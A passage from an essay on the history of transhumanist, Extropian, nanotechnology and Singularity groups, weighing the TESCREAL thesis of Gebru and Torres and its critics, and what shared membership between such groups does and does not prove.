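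Kurzweil had spoken at Foresight's conference a few months earlier. He predicted that people would merge with machines, and a graduate student stood up and called this the most hideous message in human history. According to the news report that Foresight quoted, most of the audience seemed unalarmed, and many people giggled. This suggests a shared outlook, since an audience of ordinary chemists would probably have been more disturbed, or at least more puzzled.

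The Extropians' list of frequently asked questions, by Krieger and colleagues, covered uploading, nanotechnology, cryonics and the date of the Singularity. A journalist could therefore find both Drexler's technology, nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky's goal, the Singularity, in one document under the Extropians' name.

The Extropians' mailing list was the largest meeting place, though subscribing to it meant little. James Hughes reports in *The Politics of Transhumanism* that the list and its offshoots attracted thousands of subscribers, and that most people who considered themselves extropians had never met another one. In a 1996 email with the subject line "Nanotechnology: Just the beginning", Yudkowsky described himself only as a subscriber and wrote that technologies for enhancing intelligence were "far more powerful" than the material abundance nanotechnology promised. He was disagreeing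 with Foresight's main premise, but four years later he signed himself as its Senior Associate.

### Histories of a single movement

Later writers have often told the story of all these groups as one. *Premature Prophets*, Reason's review of McCray's *The Visioneers*, traces both modern transhumanism and the idea of the Singularity to O'Neill's and Drexler's refusal to accept limits. The dates count against this, because Good published his argument for an intelligence explosion four years before O'Neill's seminar on space colonies. The reviewer also remarks that a 1929 book by the Irish scientist J. D. Bernal, which discussed space colonies and changes to the human body, reads as if it had invented transhumanism.

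The same magazine, Reason, later published a different ancestry in *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About Transhumanism and the Singularity…*, in which the writer R. U. Sirius traces the modern movement to the Extropians of the late 1980s, with the futurist FM-2030 as a forerunner. His account is easier to defend because it describes when people began to call themselves a movement, which is fairly clear. The origin of the ideas is much harder to establish.

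*Premature Prophets* contains better evidence for a political link between Foresight and the Extropians. Drexler had admired Hayek and the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick since his student days, and the anarchist writer David Friedman spoke at a nanotechnology conference at MIT in 1987. But Drexler's argument for assemblers did not depend on his politics, and he seems to have hoped that assemblers would make the politics matter less. According to McCray, he thought abundance would "defuse tensions between libertarians and socialists".

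### TESCREAL

The most ambitious grouping appears in "The TESCREAL bundle", an April 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday* by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists hope that people will merge with technology and spread through the universe. The rationalists are the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

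Gebru and Torres argue that these seven ideologies overlap, descend from the twentieth-century eugenics movement, and provide much of the motive for the race to build artificial general intelligence. They want developers to build systems with limited, well-defined purposes instead, because engineers can test such systems properly.

Their evidence about people is strong. Yudkowsky went from the Extropians' list to writing "The Singularitarian Principles" and then to founding the rationalist community. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and became one of the leading philosophers of longtermism. Goertzel helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" and wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. The institute ran the Singularity Summit to warn people about AI, but the conference also helped an AI company find funding. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting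 DeepMind, used the summit to meet Thiel, who became one of their first investors.

The argument about eugenics is weaker but has some basis. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. That is part of the word's history, but More's principles are about people choosing to change themselves, whereas the eugenicists wanted to control who had children. Gebru and Torres reply that the newer movement still ranks people by traits such as intelligence. They can point to an offensive message about race that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in 1996 and apologised for in 2023, and could also cite Moravec's remark about the poor. Such statements show that some prominent members held these attitudes, or were willing to express them, but not that any of the organisations depended on those attitudes.

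In 2023, Hughes, who had run the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh answered an earlier version of the thesis. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and complained that it left out the movement's left wing, to which Hughes belongs. Ozy Brennan objected in "The 'TESCREAL' Bungle" (*Asterisk*, 2024) that the label hides large disagreements among the people it covers. An effective altruist who pays for malaria nets, for example, need not have any view about superintelligence.

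Neighbouring views can also overlap heavily even when most people who hold the first do not hold all seven. Suppose that four in five of the people who hold each view on the list also hold the next, and that the probability at each step does not depend on the earlier ones. Then only 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, of the transhumanists at one end of the list hold all seven.

MIRI fits the thesis least well, because it wants to stop the race that the bundle is supposed to drive. A defender can answer that MIRI's staff still hope for a good future with superintelligence and disagree with the companies only about the danger. This answer has some merit, since the institute began by trying to speed up AI. But whether a technology will kill everyone is a large disagreement, and people who want to regulate AI would benefit from knowing who is on which side.

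None of the letters in TESCREAL stands for nanotechnology. Foresight's central claim, that physics permits assemblers and that they would change everything, is compatible with any of the seven ideologies but requires none of them, so a socialist chemist with no interest in living forever could believe it.

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker criticises hopes for superintelligence, space settlement and digital immortality together, as promises of salvation through technology. Grouping them makes sense for his purpose, because some of the same billionaires now hold several of these hopes. But whether each is achievable is a separate technical question, so evidence that a city on Mars is impractical doesn't help determine whether an AI can improve itself.

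Insiders also group the subjects together. For example, Foresight's fortieth-anniversary history makes Foresight in 1986 look rather more like a TESCREAL organisation than its founding book does.

### What shared members prove

The members two groups share can be a large part of one group and a small part of the other. Suppose that ten people work for a small institute and eight of them subscribe to a mailing list with 2,000 members. Eighty per cent of the institute is on the list, but only 0.4 per cent of the list belongs to the institute. This overlap is good evidence that the institute's staff knew the list's arguments, but almost no evidence of whether the other 1,992 subscribers accepted the institute's arguments.

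An outsider who inferred the Singularity Institute's beliefs from its summit speakers, or even its formal advisers, would have credited it with some views opposite to its own. A LessWrong reader complained in 2012 that the institute was warning against building a general AI without proof that it would be friendly, while two of its listed advisers, Goertzel and Stephen Omohundro, were each trying to build one. The summit's speakers included Douglas Hofstadter, who had publicly criticised Kurzweil's forecasts.

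Shared members are much better evidence of how an idea spread, who heard an objection early, and where the money came from. They also show what people in these circles felt they could take for granted, such as that technology might soon change human life completely and that it was respectable to say so. Most outsiders believed neither, so these shared assumptions were what they noticed most about all the groups.

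The groups did not have enough in common for one organisation to serve the purposes of all of them. Yudkowsky belonged to both the Extropy Institute and Foresight in May 2000. If either had been founded on the belief that self-improving AI mattered most, he would have had much less reason to start the Singularity Institute ten weeks later.
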